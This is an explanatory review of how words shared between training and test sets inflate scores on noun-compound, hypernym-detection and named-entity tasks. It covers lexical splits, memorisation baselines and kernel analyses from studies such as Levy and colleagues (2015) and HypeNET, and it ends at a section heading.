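# How words shared between training and test data inflate language models' scores on phrase-level and compositional tasks

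## How a shared word can raise a test score

Lexical overlap means that the same words occur in the training and test data even though the full phrases differ. For example, a system might learn from "travel guide" and then have to interpret "fishing guide." If "guide" on its own predicts the right answer, the system can score well without working out how the two words relate. Much of the research on this effect uses two-word phrases, where the shortcut is easy to isolate and count.

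### The tasks

A noun compound is two nouns side by side, each called a constituent. In English, the second noun is normally the head, which gives the kind of thing, and the first is the modifier, which narrows it, so olive oil is a kind of oil. The relation between the nouns is unstated and varies from compound to compound. For example, olive oil comes from olives, but baby oil is for babies. Shwartz and Waterson (2018), in *Olive Oil is Made of Olives, Baby Oil is Made for Babies*, define the classification task as picking the relation between the two words from a fixed list.

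The list of possible relations can be long. Tratz and Hovy (2010), in *A Taxonomy, Dataset, and Classifier for Automatic Noun Compound Interpretation*, sorted 17,509 compounds into 43 relations, and a later version of the collection has 19,158 compounds and 37 relations. The label depends on a word's position as well as the word itself. In *A Systematic Comparison of English Noun Compound Representations* (2019), for example, "morning coffee" is labelled TIME and "coffee cup" is labelled CONTAINED. People find the labelling hard too. The pooled votes of online annotators on 150 compounds matched Tratz and Hovy's own labels for only 59 percent.

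Hypernym detection is the task of deciding whether one word names a kind of what another word names. For example, every scientist is a person (Gupta, Boleda and Padó, 2018, *Instantiation*), but not every person is a scientist, so the order of the pair matters. Idiom detection is the task of spotting phrases whose meaning does not follow from their parts, such as "couch potato", which is not a kind of potato (Dima, 2016, *On the Compositionality and Semantic Interpretation of English Noun Compounds*).

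In compositional tasks, the parts determine the whole, and a system has to understand new combinations of words it knows. For example, a system trained on red circles and blue squares might be tested on a red square. Training and test data have to share words, since nobody can interpret a phrase made entirely of unknown words. Researchers therefore use a combination split, which lets the two sets share words but keeps certain combinations out of training. A system can still earn points on such a test by memorizing single words when one word is enough to determine the answer.

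### Training data, test data and the score

In supervised classification, a program learns from correctly labelled examples how to label new inputs (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026, *Naive Bayes, Text Classification, and Sentiment*). Researchers divide the examples into a training set, from which the program learns; a validation set, on which they compare settings; and a test set, which they hold back for the final score. Gupta and colleagues put 80 percent of their data in the training set and 10 percent in each of the other two. The simplest way to divide the examples is at random, which is called a random split.

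A random split of a list without duplicates guarantees that every test phrase is new. It guarantees nothing about the words. Dima worked with 27,220 different compounds built from only 4,761 heads, so a head occurs in nearly six compounds on average. Suppose a random split sends 70 percent of the compounds to training, and take a head that occurs in exactly six. If one of the six lands in the test set, the chance that all five others have missed the training set is about 0.3⁵, or one in 400. The new phrase almost certainly has an old head. (A head that occurs only once in the list is new whenever it lands in the test set, so some unseen words remain.)

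Words shared with the training set are a problem in the validation set as well as the test set. *Improving Hypernymy Detection with an Integrated Path-based and Distributional Method* (2016), a study of word pairs such as "scientist" and "person", reports that a validation set containing words from the training set rewards memorisation when researchers tune the settings. The tuned system then does worse than it could on a test set of new words.

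Many of the scores below are F1 scores. Precision is the share of a system's positive answers that are right, and recall is the share of the true cases it finds. F1 combines the two as 2PR / (P + R), which stays low if either is low. In *Memorization vs. Generalization*, Elangovan, He and Verspoor (2021) trained a system to pick out gene names in biomedical text. Its precision was 0.775 and its recall was 0.864, which gives an F1 of 0.817. Where a task has many labels, researchers compute F1 for each label and average the results.

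### A toy example

An invented training set contains three compounds, "travel guide", "fishing guide" and "city guide", all labeled TOPIC because the modifier names the guide's subject. The test set contains "wine guide" and "museum guide", also labeled TOPIC, and "user guide", labeled USER-RECIPIENT because the guide is for users, not about them.

A rule that ignores the modifier and answers TOPIC whenever the head is "guide" gets two out of three right. For TOPIC, its precision is 2/3 and its recall is 1, which gives an F1 of 0.8. For USER-RECIPIENT, its F1 is 0. The rule doesn't use the relation between the two words, which is what the task is about. Dima reported that trained neural classifiers made the same error on "user guide".

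Lexical memorisation is learning that one word in one slot predicts the label, whatever the other word is. A single-word baseline predicts the label from only one constituent, to show how well a system can score through such memorisation alone. Any system said to interpret compounds should beat this baseline by a clear margin.

Now suppose the training set contains "travel story" (TOPIC), "voter pamphlet" (USER-RECIPIENT) and many other compounds, none of which shares a word with the test set. This is a lexical split. (A head split keeps only the heads distinct, and a modifier split only the modifiers.) The rule has no entry for "guide" and needs a fallback. If it always predicts OBJECTIVE, the most common of the collection's 37 relations and the label of "leaf blower", it scores zero out of three. If it picks one of the 37 relations at random, it gets one in 37 right on average.

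A system that represents what words mean has more information to use. *Paraphrase to Explicate* (2018) illustrates the hope behind the lexical split with the example of inferring the relation in "pear tart" from "apple cake". By the same reasoning, the system can label "user guide" correctly because users relate to a guide roughly as voters relate to a pamphlet. But similarity can also transfer a memorised label. A system that has only learned to associate "pamphlet" with USER-RECIPIENT, and treats "guide" as a near-synonym of "pamphlet", will give all three test compounds that label and score one out of three.

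Removing "guide" from the task's training data does not erase what a modern language model learned about the word in pretraining, an earlier round of training on very large amounts of general text. Lexical exposure is the wider term for every occurrence of a word in a model's training data, including pretraining data, and the contexts it appeared in.

### The arithmetic of inflation

Let q be the share of test items whose words occurred in training. Then

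overall score = q × score on items with seen words + (1 − q) × score on items with unseen words.

In this invented example, model X gets 80 percent right on items with seen words and 40 percent on items with unseen words. On a test where the share of items with seen words, q, is 0.9, its overall score is 0.72 + 0.04 = 76 percent. On a test where q is 0.3, it is 0.24 + 0.28 = 52 percent. The model's abilities are the same on both tests, and the 24-point gap is the difference in q (0.6) times the difference between its scores on seen and unseen words (40 points). Model Y gets 72 percent on seen words and 55 percent on unseen ones. It scores lower than X on the high-overlap test, 70 to 76, but higher on the low-overlap test, 60 to 52. The ranking of the two models therefore depends on the make-up of the test, and it flips at a q of about 0.65.

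A similar effect appears in real data. In *Contextualized Embeddings in Named-Entity Recognition*, Taillé, Guigue and Gallinari (2020) studied systems that find names of people, places and organisations in text. They sorted the names in each test set into names that appeared in training with the same label, names that shared a word with a training name of the same type, and new names. They trained and tested on two standard datasets, CoNLL03 and OntoNotes, and compared several word representations, including BERT, a pretrained language model, and GloVe, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector.

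| Names in the test set | CoNLL03 share | BERT F1 | GloVe F1 | OntoNotes share | BERT F1 | GloVe F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seen | 52% | 95.7 | 95.1 | 69% | 96.9 | 96.2 |
| Partly seen | 20% | 88.8 | 85.3 | 20% | 88.6 | 82.9 |
| New | 28% | 82.2 | 81.1 | 11% | 81.1 | 63.8 |
| All | | 90.5 | 89.3 | | 93.5 | 90.4 |

The formula holds exactly for accuracy and only approximately for F1, but weighting BERT's three scores by the shares reproduces its totals, 90.5 on CoNLL03 and 93.5 on OntoNotes. Weighting BERT's CoNLL03 scores by the OntoNotes shares instead raises the total from 90.5 to 92.8, so the difference in shares alone accounts for about 2.3 of the 3 points between the collections. GloVe scored 17 points lower on new names in OntoNotes than in CoNLL03, but its overall score was still higher on OntoNotes.

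The mix of seen and new names does not explain every difference in scores between datasets. Taillé and colleagues also used WNUT, a small collection of tweets and online comments in which no test name exactly repeats a training name and 88 percent are new. BERT's overall F1 there was 57.0. Weighting its CoNLL03 scores by the WNUT shares would give about 83. The 26-point gap must have other causes, such as the language of tweets or the smaller training set. *Separating Retention from Extraction in the Evaluation of End-to-end Relation Extraction* (2021) describes two ways to measure the effect of overlap: scoring seen and unseen items separately, or testing on a different dataset with less overlap. Separate scores on one test set are cleaner evidence, because changing the dataset changes q and much else.

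Memory of a word from training can help or hurt on a test item, so an average over seen items mixes the two effects. The rule gets "user guide" wrong because its head is familiar. *Rethinking Generalization of Neural Models* (2020) reports the same pattern for names in CoNLL data, where a test name that had a different label in training was harder than a name that never appeared in training.

### Other kinds of overlap

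"Lexical overlap" can also mean the words shared by the two texts inside one test item. *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training* (Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar, 2022) uses the term this way, and measures overlap as the number of distinct words the two texts share divided by the number in the shorter text. In paraphrase tests, a model judges whether two sentences mean the same, and in inference tests, whether one follows from the other. "The doctors visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctors" have an overlap of 100 percent, but neither follows from the other. A model that treats shared words as a sign that sentences match in meaning or that one follows from the other will get this pair wrong. It will do so even if "doctors", "visited" and "lawyer" never occurred in training, so a lexical split doesn't prevent this error. In what follows, lexical overlap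 means words shared between training and test data.

Copied test items are a separate problem. Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel (2020), in *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets*, examined three collections of factual questions, all randomly split and free of exact duplicates. About 30 percent of the test questions had a paraphrase in the training set, usually differing by a word or two. On one collection, a model that answered from memory alone got 67.6 percent of the repeated questions right, but only 0.8 percent of the questions whose answers had not occurred in training. Returning the answer to the most similar training question scored 26.7 percent overall, compared with 26.5 percent for the model.

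Copies can also enter when researchers divide items from the same document between training and test data. Elangovan and colleagues compared two splits of a collection about protein interactions, in which one sentence can yield several items. When they kept all items from a document on the same side of the split, their best system's F1 fell from 77.9 to 64.4. The system saw placeholders instead of protein names, so it could not have been remembering the names.

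Deleting the copies from a dataset does not fix the "guide" problem, because "wine guide" is not a copy of "travel guide". Some overlap falls between a copy and a shared word. *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors"* (2026) examines models trained on ten or a hundred strings from artificial languages. Test error was lower where more of the test strings had also occurred in training, with a correlation of −0.75 for ten training strings. According to the comment, counting identical strings understates the advantage, because a model that memorises also gains when new test strings share pieces with training strings.

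### What the memory of a word is worth

Some of what the "guide" rule captures is legitimate knowledge. Guides usually are about something, and a person reading "lichen guide" for the first time probably relies on that fact too. Elangovan and colleagues, who want overlap measured and reported, concede that the ability to memorise is "not necessarily a disadvantage" when a model has enough varied training data. Lewis and colleagues consider reliable recall of answers seen in training the most basic ability a question-answering system should have.

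Compounds also recur in real text. When Tratz and Hovy drew compounds from *New York Times* articles in proportion to their frequency, they had to discard 94 before they had 150 that were missing from their training set. About 38.5 percent of the compounds they drew were therefore already in the training set. On the 150 new ones, their classifier agreed with their own labels 51 percent of the time. If we assume it got every familiar compound right, the mixture formula gives 0.385 + 0.615 × 0.51, or about 70 percent on running newspaper text. That is the relevant figure for processing a newspaper archive, even though part of it comes from memorized compounds. The 51 percent figure is the relevant one for judging whether the classifier can interpret a compound it has never met, though it still includes any benefit from familiar heads and modifiers.

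## Hypernym detection and the discovery of lexical memorisation (2012–2015)

### What the early classifiers seemed to learn

Hypernym detection in the early 2010s relied on distributional vectors, which are lists of numbers that summarise the contexts in which a word occurs in a large body of text. "Cat" and "dog" get similar vectors because they occur near many of the same words. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Cosine cannot detect hypernyms by itself because it gives (cat, animal) and (animal, cat) the same score, and gives "cat" and "dog" a high score although neither is a kind of the other.

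One response was to design asymmetric formulas by hand, such as balAPinc, which measures how far the contexts of the narrower word are included among those of the broader one. Baroni, Bernardi and colleagues (2012), in *Entailment above the word level in distributional semantics*, trained a classifier instead. They compressed each word's vector to 300 numbers, joined the two vectors of each pair end to end (concatenation), and gave the resulting 600 numbers to a support vector machine (SVM), which looks for the boundary that best separates positive from negative examples.

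Their noun collection had 2,770 pairs, half of them positive. The positive pairs, such as (pope, leader), came from WordNet, a hand-built database of word relations. They made the negative pairs by reversing a third of the positive ones and shuffling words among the others. In ten-fold cross-validation, the SVM labelled each tenth of the pairs after training on the other nine tenths, and it got 88.6 percent right. balAPinc got about 70 percent.

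Baroni and colleagues attributed the success to their SVM's polynomial kernel, which uses products of input numbers as well as the numbers themselves, and so could in principle pick up how the two words interact. They conjectured that this was fundamental, since entailment should depend on the relation between the words and not on the character of each. Researchers who subtracted one word's vector from the other's similarly hoped that the difference between "animal" and "cat" would resemble the difference between "fruit" and "banana".

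The same study gave an early sign of trouble in an experiment on phrases such as "many dogs", which entails "some dogs". One version of the classifier received only the vectors of the two quantifiers ("many" and "some"). When Baroni and colleagues kept one pair of quantifiers out of training, this version got 70.2 percent right. When they kept one quantifier out entirely, it got 56.0 percent, not far above the 53.1 percent that cosine similarity achieved. They concluded that this version had learned ad hoc rules, such as that "all" entails every other quantifier. They did not run the equivalent test on nouns, where cross-validation divided the data by pair and not by word, so "leader" could occur in both training and test pairs.

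### The warnings of 2014

Three studies published in 2014 noticed that shared words were raising scores, and each dealt with it differently.

In January 2014, Turney and Mohammad pointed out in *Experiments with Three Approaches to Recognizing Lexical Entailment* that random cross-validation gave relatively high scores on one of their datasets because a test pair often shared a word with several training pairs. They added a "clustered" evaluation, which puts pairs that share a word into the same fold. Some words occurred in too many pairs to separate the ten folds perfectly, so they kept each of the most common words within one fold and let a few rarer words appear in more than one.

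In *Inclusive yet Selective*, published in August, Roller, Erk and Boleda (2014) trained a classifier on BLESS, a dataset that pairs 200 concrete nouns, such as "van" and "horse", with their hypernyms, their parts, their sister terms (a cat is a sister term of a dog) and random nouns. The classifier had to identify which of these four relations each pair had. They tested one of the 200 nouns at a time, training on the other 199 and removing any training pair that contained a word from the test pairs.

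With concatenated vectors, an SVM scored .98 when test words could appear in training and .76 when they could not. A classifier given the difference of the two vectors and the squares of those differences scored .90 and .84, so it was worse than the SVM in the first condition and better in the second. Roller and colleagues took the .98 to mean that the concatenation classifier was memorising, not learning hypernymy.

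The third study, also from August, was *Learning to Distinguish Hypernyms and Co-Hyponyms* by Weeds, Clarke and colleagues (2014). They made a balanced set of 1,976 pairs from BLESS, on which their SVMs got over 95 percent right. As a control, they replaced every word's vector with a list of 1,000 random numbers. Random vectors identify each word but hold no information about its meaning, so "cat" is no closer to "dog" than to "hammer". The scores were not significantly different, so the classifiers did not need the words' meanings to do well on this set.

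Weeds and colleagues then removed from training every pair that contained a test word. Random vectors now scored at most 52 percent, and real vectors scored well below 95:

- an SVM that saw only the vector of the second word got 75 percent;
- an SVM on the difference of the vectors got 74 percent;
- an SVM on the concatenated vectors got 68 percent;
- always giving the most frequent training label got 54 percent.

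The best method for deciding whether a cat is an animal was therefore to use only the second word, "animal". Weeds and colleagues interpreted this fairly optimistically, suggesting that general words share features whatever their topic, and that an SVM can learn those features and apply them to words it has never seen. To give the two-word methods a fairer chance, they built a second collection from WordNet, in which no word occurs twice in the same position. There the difference method scored 75 percent and the second word alone 69 percent, so including the first word added only about six points.

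### A classifier that can only memorise

Levy, Remus and colleagues (2015) tested these observations systematically in *Do Supervised Distributional Methods Really Learn Lexical Inference Relations?* They used five collections of word pairs (x, y), with each pair labelled for whether x entails y. In two collections, every positive pair consists of a word and its hypernym. The others cover broader kinds of entailment, such as that between coat and warmth.

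| Collection | Pairs | Positive | How the pairs arose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kotlerman | 2,940 | 880 | Nouns with similar contexts, labelled by hand |
| BLESS | 14,547 | 1,337 | Hypernyms as positives; parts, sister terms and random nouns as negatives |
| Baroni | 2,770 | 1,385 | WordNet hypernyms; negatives made from the words of the positives |
| Turney | 1,692 | 920 | Crowdsourced pairs in 79 relations, each relation marked as entailing or not |
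| Levy | 12,602 | 945 | Nouns taken from hand-labelled entailments between medical statements |

They built nine representations of each word from Wikipedia text, combining three definitions of context with three ways of computing a vector. A word's context was either the five words on each side of it, the two words on each side marked with their positions, or the words grammatically linked to it. The vector was either a long list of association strengths, a version of that list compressed to 500 numbers, or the output of word2vec, which learns vectors by predicting which words occur together.

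For each representation, they trained logistic regression (a standard linear classifier) and SVMs on each of four inputs: the two vectors concatenated, their difference, the vector of x alone, and the vector of y alone. Testing so many combinations makes it hard to blame a bad result on one unlucky choice.

Levy and colleagues named lexical memorisation and tested it directly. They divided each collection at random, with 70 percent of the pairs for training, 5 percent for validation and 25 percent for testing. They trained a classifier whose only input was the identity of y, the second word in each pair, coded as a list with a 1 in the position reserved for that word and 0 everywhere else. This code contains nothing about meaning, so the classifier could only learn how strongly each second word predicted a positive label. They then added the distributional vectors to the input and trained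 again. The table gives the F1 of the best classifier of each kind.

| Collection | Identity of y only | With vectors added | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kotlerman | .346 | .437 | .091 |
| BLESS | .960 | .960 | .000 |
| Baroni | .638 | .802 | .164 |
| Turney | .644 | .747 | .103 |
| Levy | .302 | .370 | .068 |

On BLESS, a classifier given no information about the first word or the meaning of the second matched the best system with access to both words, so the vectors added nothing. On the other datasets, the memorising classifier scored .07 to .16 below the full one, and Levy and colleagues concluded that much of the vectors' apparent success was memorisation.

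That conclusion is well supported on BLESS and on the Levy collection, and less so on the other three. Sanchez Carmona and Riedel (2017), in *How Well Can We Predict Hypernyms from Word Embeddings?*, point out that a rule that answers "yes" to every pair already has an F1 of 66 percent on a balanced collection. If a share p of the pairs is positive, the rule has a recall of 1 and a precision of p, so its F1 is 2p / (1 + p). At the proportions in the first table, that gives about .17 on BLESS and .14 on Levy, but .46 on Kotlerman, .67 on Baroni and .70 on Turney. The memorising classifier scores far above the rule on BLESS and Levy, but below it on the other three. On Baroni, the rule beats the classifier's .638 without looking at any words, so the closeness of .638 to .802 is weak evidence for the conclusion.

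### The lexical split, step by step

To stop memorisation in the rest of their experiments, Levy and colleagues divided the words and not the pairs:

1. List every word that occurs in the collection.
2. Assign each word at random to a training vocabulary or a test vocabulary.
3. Put a pair in the training set if both its words are training words, and in the test set if both are test words.
4. Discard every pair with one word of each kind.

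Suppose "cat", "animal", "hammer" and "tool" are training words, and "dog", "banana", "apple" and "fruit" are test words. Then (cat, animal) and (hammer, tool) go into the training set, and (banana, fruit) and (apple, fruit) go into the test set. The pair (dog, animal) is discarded because it combines a test word with a training word.

If a fraction p of the words are assigned to training, and the two words of a pair are assigned independently, then p² of the pairs go to training, (1 − p)² go to the test set, and 2p(1 − p) are discarded because their words fall on different sides of the split. An even split discards half the pairs and leaves a quarter for each set. Levy and colleagues lost about half of each collection.

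Later work, including *Improving Hypernymy Detection with an Integrated Path-based and Distributional Method*, credits this procedure to Levy and colleagues. The 2014 studies by Roller and colleagues and Weeds and colleagues had the same aim, but they kept every test pair and removed the training pairs that shared words with the test pairs, which has to be done again for each test fold. Levy and colleagues produced one fixed training set and one fixed test set with no words in common, which other researchers could download and reuse.

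The next table shows the best trained classifier's results before and after the change. The last two columns, also from the lexical split, show results for the best classifier given only the vector of y, and for cosine similarity between x and y with a cut-off chosen on the validation set.

| Collection | Best, random split | Best, lexical split | Vector of y only | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
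| Kotlerman | .437 | .408 | .375 | .461 |
| BLESS | .960 | .665 | .637 | .197 |
| Baroni | .802 | .774 | .663 | .788 |
| Turney | .747 | .696 | .649 | .642 |
| Levy | .370 | .324 | .324 | .231 |

BLESS loses almost 30 points, while the other four datasets lose between 3 and 5. If the size of the drop measured memorisation, memorisation would be a serious problem on only one of the five.

The way the collections were made explains much of the contrast. Roller and Erk (2016), in *Relations such as Hypernymy*, observe that the negative pairs in the Baroni collection consist of the same words as the positive pairs. "Leader" is the second word in (pope, leader), but it can also appear in a false, shuffled pair, so remembering it helps little. In BLESS, the negatives are parts, sister terms and random nouns. A word like "animal" is typically the second word in a BLESS pair because it is a hypernym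 of the first, so a classifier that remembers it is nearly always right. Because BLESS rewarded memorisation the most, a lexical split could lower scores on it the most.

Some of the drop in scores on BLESS must also come from training on fewer pairs, though researchers soon disagreed about how much. Weeds and colleagues had already seen this problem on a related task, finding sister terms in BLESS. If the test word is "robin", removing every training pair that shares a word with its test pairs leaves almost no pairs about birds to learn from.

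The right-hand columns of the table are as damaging as the drop. On four of the five collections, a classifier trained only on the vector of y scores within 5 points of the best classifier, and on the Levy collection it is the best. Cosine similarity, which learns only a cut-off, beats every trained classifier on the Kotlerman and Baroni collections. On Turney, the best trained score, .696, is roughly what a rule that always answers "yes" would get. The small drops on these collections therefore don't show that the classifiers had learned the relation, because they had little relational knowledge to lose.

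### Is a banana an animal?

A classifier that does well on a lexical split cannot be remembering the test words, but it may still be ignoring the relation between them. Levy and colleagues suspected that the classifiers were learning whether y is a "prototypical hypernym", the sort of word that names a category, and to a lesser extent whether x is the sort of word that names an instance. The vectors of category words such as "fruit" and "animal" share features, so a classifier can recognise "fruit" as a category word without having seen it in training.

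Levy and colleagues tested for this by recombining words from the positive pairs in the test set. For example, the instance and category words in (cat, animal), (banana, fruit) and (hammer, tool) can be combined in nine ways. Removing the three true pairs leaves six, such as (banana, animal) and (cat, tool), in which the category doesn't fit the instance. They ran the trained classifiers on a sample of such pairs and measured how often the classifiers labelled them positive, which they called the match error. They compared this with the classifiers' recall on the true pairs.

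A classifier that had learned the relation would combine high recall with a match error near zero. One that could not tell matched from mismatched pairs would have equal rates. Across all the collections and configurations, the best-fitting line was

match error = 0.935 × recall.

A classifier that accepts 80 percent of the true pairs, such as (cat, animal), can therefore be expected to accept about 75 percent of the mismatched ones, such as (banana, animal).

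The method somewhat overstates the match error because some recombined pairs happen to be true. For example, (cat, animal) and (dog, mammal) produce (cat, mammal), and a "yes" to that pair counts as an error. This could only account for a ratio of 0.935 if nearly all the recombined pairs were true, and they plainly aren't.

The test also shows how a classifier with this defect can have a respectable F1. In the ordinary BLESS test set, most negative pairs have a second word that does not look like a category, such as a part of an animal or a random noun, so a classifier can reject them without any knowledge of the first word. Rejecting mismatched pairs requires that knowledge, but the standard test sets contained few of them.

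Levy and colleagues also trained logistic regression on concatenated vectors to see which features it used. Each vector entry recorded how strongly a word is associated with a given neighbour in a given position, so the entries for y with the greatest weight were easy to interpret. Some were specific to one collection, such as "psychosomatic" just before the word in the medical data, where many words entail "symptom". Others worked across collections. These included "any", "every" or "other" just before the word and "such" or "including" just after it, which are signs of a category word, as in "other animals" or "animals such as cats". In the Turney collection, where 77 percent of the positive pairs are not hypernyms, the top entries included "of" just after the word and "their" just before it, which suit a part or a quality of something, like the legs of a chair.

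### Why the classifier never compares the two words

The cause lies in the arithmetic of the classifier, and no amount of training data of the same kind removes it. An SVM labels a new pair by comparing it with training pairs. A function called the kernel gives the similarity between the new pair (x, y) and a training pair (xₛ, yₛ), and the classifier adds up these similarities, counting positive training pairs for and negative ones against. For concatenated vectors and a linear kernel, the similarity is

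K = x·xₛ + y·yₛ.

The dot is the inner product, which equals the cosine here because all the vectors have length 1. So the kernel compares x with the training x and y with the training y. It has no x·y term, which would measure how similar "banana" and "animal" are.

Subtracting the vectors instead gives

K = (y − x)·(yₛ − xₛ) = x·xₛ + y·yₛ − x·yₛ − y·xₛ.

The two new terms lower the score when the x of one pair resembles the y of the other. Like the earlier terms, they compare new words with training words, and x·y is still missing.

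Roller and Erk reach the same result with a shorter argument. A linear classifier multiplies its input by learned weights. If the input is two vectors, x and y, joined end to end, the weights split into a part a that applies to x and a part b that applies to y, and the score of the pair is a·x + b·y. The score is therefore how much x looks like an instance plus how much y looks like a category. In their example, a classifier that has learned that "animal" is usually entailed will predict that a sofa is an animal.

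An example with invented numbers shows how strict this constraint is. The instance scores are 0.4 for "cat" and 0.3 for "banana", the category scores are 0.9 for "animal" and 0.8 for "fruit", and the classifier answers "yes" when a pair's two scores add up to more than 1. It correctly accepts (cat, animal) at 1.3 and (banana, fruit) at 1.1, but it also accepts (banana, animal) and (cat, fruit), both at 1.2. Other numbers would not fix this, because the two true pairs and the two false pairs use the same four words and so always have the same total, here 2.4. If both true pairs are above the cut-off, at least one of the false pairs must be too. A linear classifier that accepts a group of true pairs must therefore accept at least half of the mismatched pairs made by swapping words between them, whatever its training data and however good its vectors.

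Levy and colleagues reply to Baroni and colleagues' conjecture about polynomial kernels that these kernels also lack x·y and so have the same flaw. They are right about the formula, but squaring the linear kernel does produce a kind of interaction, the term 2(x·xₛ)(y·yₛ), which is large only when both words resemble the two words of the *same* training pair. The pair (banana, animal) gets little from this term because it resembles (cat, animal) only in its second word. However, the term can help only when a new pair resembles a training pair, and close matches are scarcer on a lexical split. This interaction was not enough in practice. Levy and colleagues included quadratic kernels among the classifiers they trained, and the match error still followed recall.

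### An attempted repair

If the missing term is the problem, the obvious remedy is to put it back, and Levy and colleagues tried two ways of doing so. One was an existing kernel, the radial basis function (RBF), applied to the difference of the vectors. It depends on the distance between y − x and yₛ − xₛ, and the length of y − x depends in turn on x·y, so the similarity of the two words gets in indirectly. The other was a new kernel that includes the term openly:

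K = (x·y × xₛ·yₛ)^(α/2) × (x·xₛ × y·yₛ)^((1−α)/2).

The first bracket measures how related the words are within each pair, and the second compares the new pair with the training pair as before. The parameter α sets the balance between them, from only the second bracket at α = 0 to only the first at α = 1.

The match error fell to 0.618 times recall. A classifier that accepts 80 percent of the true pairs would now accept about 49 percent of the mismatched ones, down from 75 percent. This is an improvement, but still a very bad rate for a system meant to detect hypernyms.

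The effect on F1, again on the lexical split, was smaller and uneven. The table compares SVMs only.

| Collection | Better linear kernel | RBF on the difference | New kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kotlerman | .367 | .407 | .332 |
| BLESS | .665 | .636 | .687 |
| Baroni | .769 | .848 | .859 |
| Turney | .696 | .691 | .641 |
| Levy | .229 | .252 | .244 |

The new kernel gained 9 points on Baroni, where plain cosine was already better than the linear classifiers. A measure of relatedness should help most on this collection, since many of its negative pairs are shuffled, unrelated words. The kernel gained about 2 points on BLESS and on Levy, and lost 4 on Kotlerman and 6 on Turney. On Levy, neither kernel came near the .324 of the classifier that used only y. Levy and colleagues called the improvement incremental and attributed part of it to the kernels being non-linear, not to the restored term.

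Relatedness is also not enough to detect hypernyms. The term x·y can show that "banana" and "animal" are far apart, but it is just as high for (cat, dog), where neither word is a hypernym of the other, as for many true pairs. It cannot show which word in a pair is the hypernym, because x·y equals y·x.

Levy and colleagues suspected that the missing information might not be in the vectors. When a text contains "animals such as cats", the vector of "animal" records that "such" came after it, and the vector of "cat" records that "such" came two words before it. Neither records that the two words were in the same phrase. A classifier given only the two vectors can only use the fact that one word tends to introduce examples and the other tends to be an example, which is equally true of "animal" and "banana". Levy and colleagues therefore recommended adding evidence from text in which both words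 occur together, such as the patterns that connect them.

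## Is the lexical split a fair test? Follow-ups of 2016–2018

A lexical split prevents a classifier from memorising test words, but it also discards pairs, leaving less training data. It can change the test set too, since a different selection of words brings different relations and a different share of positive pairs. Levy and colleagues' best F1 on BLESS fell by almost 30 points under a lexical split, but they did not train on a random sample cut to the same size, so the drop reflects both lost memorisation and these side effects. Studies from the next three years give some idea of how large the side effects are.

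### HypeNET: one dataset, two splits

Levy and colleagues had recommended using text in which both words occur together, and Vered Shwartz, Yoav Goldberg and Ido Dagan did so in HypeNET, described in *Improving Hypernymy Detection with an Integrated Path-based and Distributional Method*. For each pair, HypeNET collects the Wikipedia sentences that contain both words and reduces each sentence to the chain of grammatical links between the two words, called a dependency path. For example, "Parrot is a bird" becomes "X is Y". A neural network that reads sequences step by step turns each path into a vector, and HypeNET averages these vectors to classify the pair. An integrated version adds the distributional vectors of the two words.

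The dataset has 70,679 pairs from WordNet and three other knowledge bases, with four negative pairs for every positive one. The negative pairs are also related, for example as part and whole, so a classifier can't identify them just by checking whether the words are related. The random split put 70 percent of the pairs in training, 25 percent in the test set and 5 percent in validation. The lexical split aimed for the same proportions but gave each set its own vocabulary, which left only 28,295 pairs and shrank the training set from 49,475 pairs to 20,335.

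That loss is about what we would expect if words were assigned to the sets at random. If the surviving pairs are to divide in shares a, b and c, random assignment keeps a fraction 1 / (√a + √b + √c)² of all pairs. For 70, 25 and 5 percent this gives 41 percent, and the actual figure was 40. Giving validation its own vocabulary adds considerably to the loss, since about 52 percent of the pairs would survive with only two sets in a ratio of 70 to 30.

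Shwartz, Goldberg and Dagan accepted this drawback because tuning on validation pairs that share words with the training set rewards memorisation. Levy and colleagues had taken their validation pairs from the training side. The chosen settings did differ between the splits, with the best classifier based on word vectors alone using 300-dimensional vectors on the random split and 100-dimensional vectors on the lexical one. *Concurrent Learning of Semantic Relations* (2018), however, uses a lexical split whose validation set still shares words with the training set.

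The table gives the F1 of each method on both versions. "Snow" is an older classifier that uses each exact dependency path as a separate feature. Its generalised version also replaces parts of a path with wildcards.

| Method | Random split | Lexical split | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | .589 | .556 | .033 |
| Snow, generalised paths | .676 | .624 | .052 |
| HypeNET, paths only | .761 | .660 | .101 |
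| SLQS (untrained) | .589 | .464 | .125 |
| Best classifier on word vectors | .746 | .637 | .109 |
| HypeNET, integrated | .901 | .700 | .201 |

The most informative row is SLQS, a formula that compares how general the contexts of the two words are. It uses labelled pairs only to choose a cut-off and the number of contexts to consider, so it cannot memorise words, yet it lost more than the trained classifier on word vectors. At least for SLQS, the lexical test set was itself harder. One reason may be a different mix of relations. In samples of 50 false positives, part–whole pairs made up 38 percent on the random split and 48 percent on the lexical one, though a difference of five pairs is weak evidence. SLQS's 12.5-point drop does not measure the effect of the harder test on every other method, since the Snow classifiers lost only 3 to 5 points.

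Integrated HypeNET shows a clearer sign of memorisation. Adding the two word vectors to the paths raised the score by 14 points on the random split but only 4 on the lexical split, so most of what the vectors contributed depended on having seen the words in training.

Shwartz, Goldberg and Dagan explain HypeNET's drop differently. On the random split, it learned specific paths such as "X is Y published", which suits magazines, and "X is Y produced", which suits films. On the lexical split, it learned only the general "X is Y", which also matches sentences like "chocolate is a big problem". This over-generalisation, as they call it, would explain why integrated HypeNET's precision fell from .913 to .809. But its recall fell much further, from .890 to .617, so the drop came mainly from missed true pairs, which a too-general path does not explain.

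They also defend the random split as the more realistic test. They argue that, in practice, a new pair usually contains at least one word the system has seen in training, and that how often that word was a hypernym is useful information. They suspect that pairs of two unseen words are too rare to justify training on a lexical split.

A lexical split doesn't have to lower a system's scores much if the system has another source of information about new words. *Term Definitions Help Hypernymy Detection* (2018) describes models that use the definitions of the two words. On WordNet pairs, their scores on the two splits were mostly within 2 to 3 percent of each other, while another system in the comparison lost 11.5 percent.

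### HyperLex: what else a split changes

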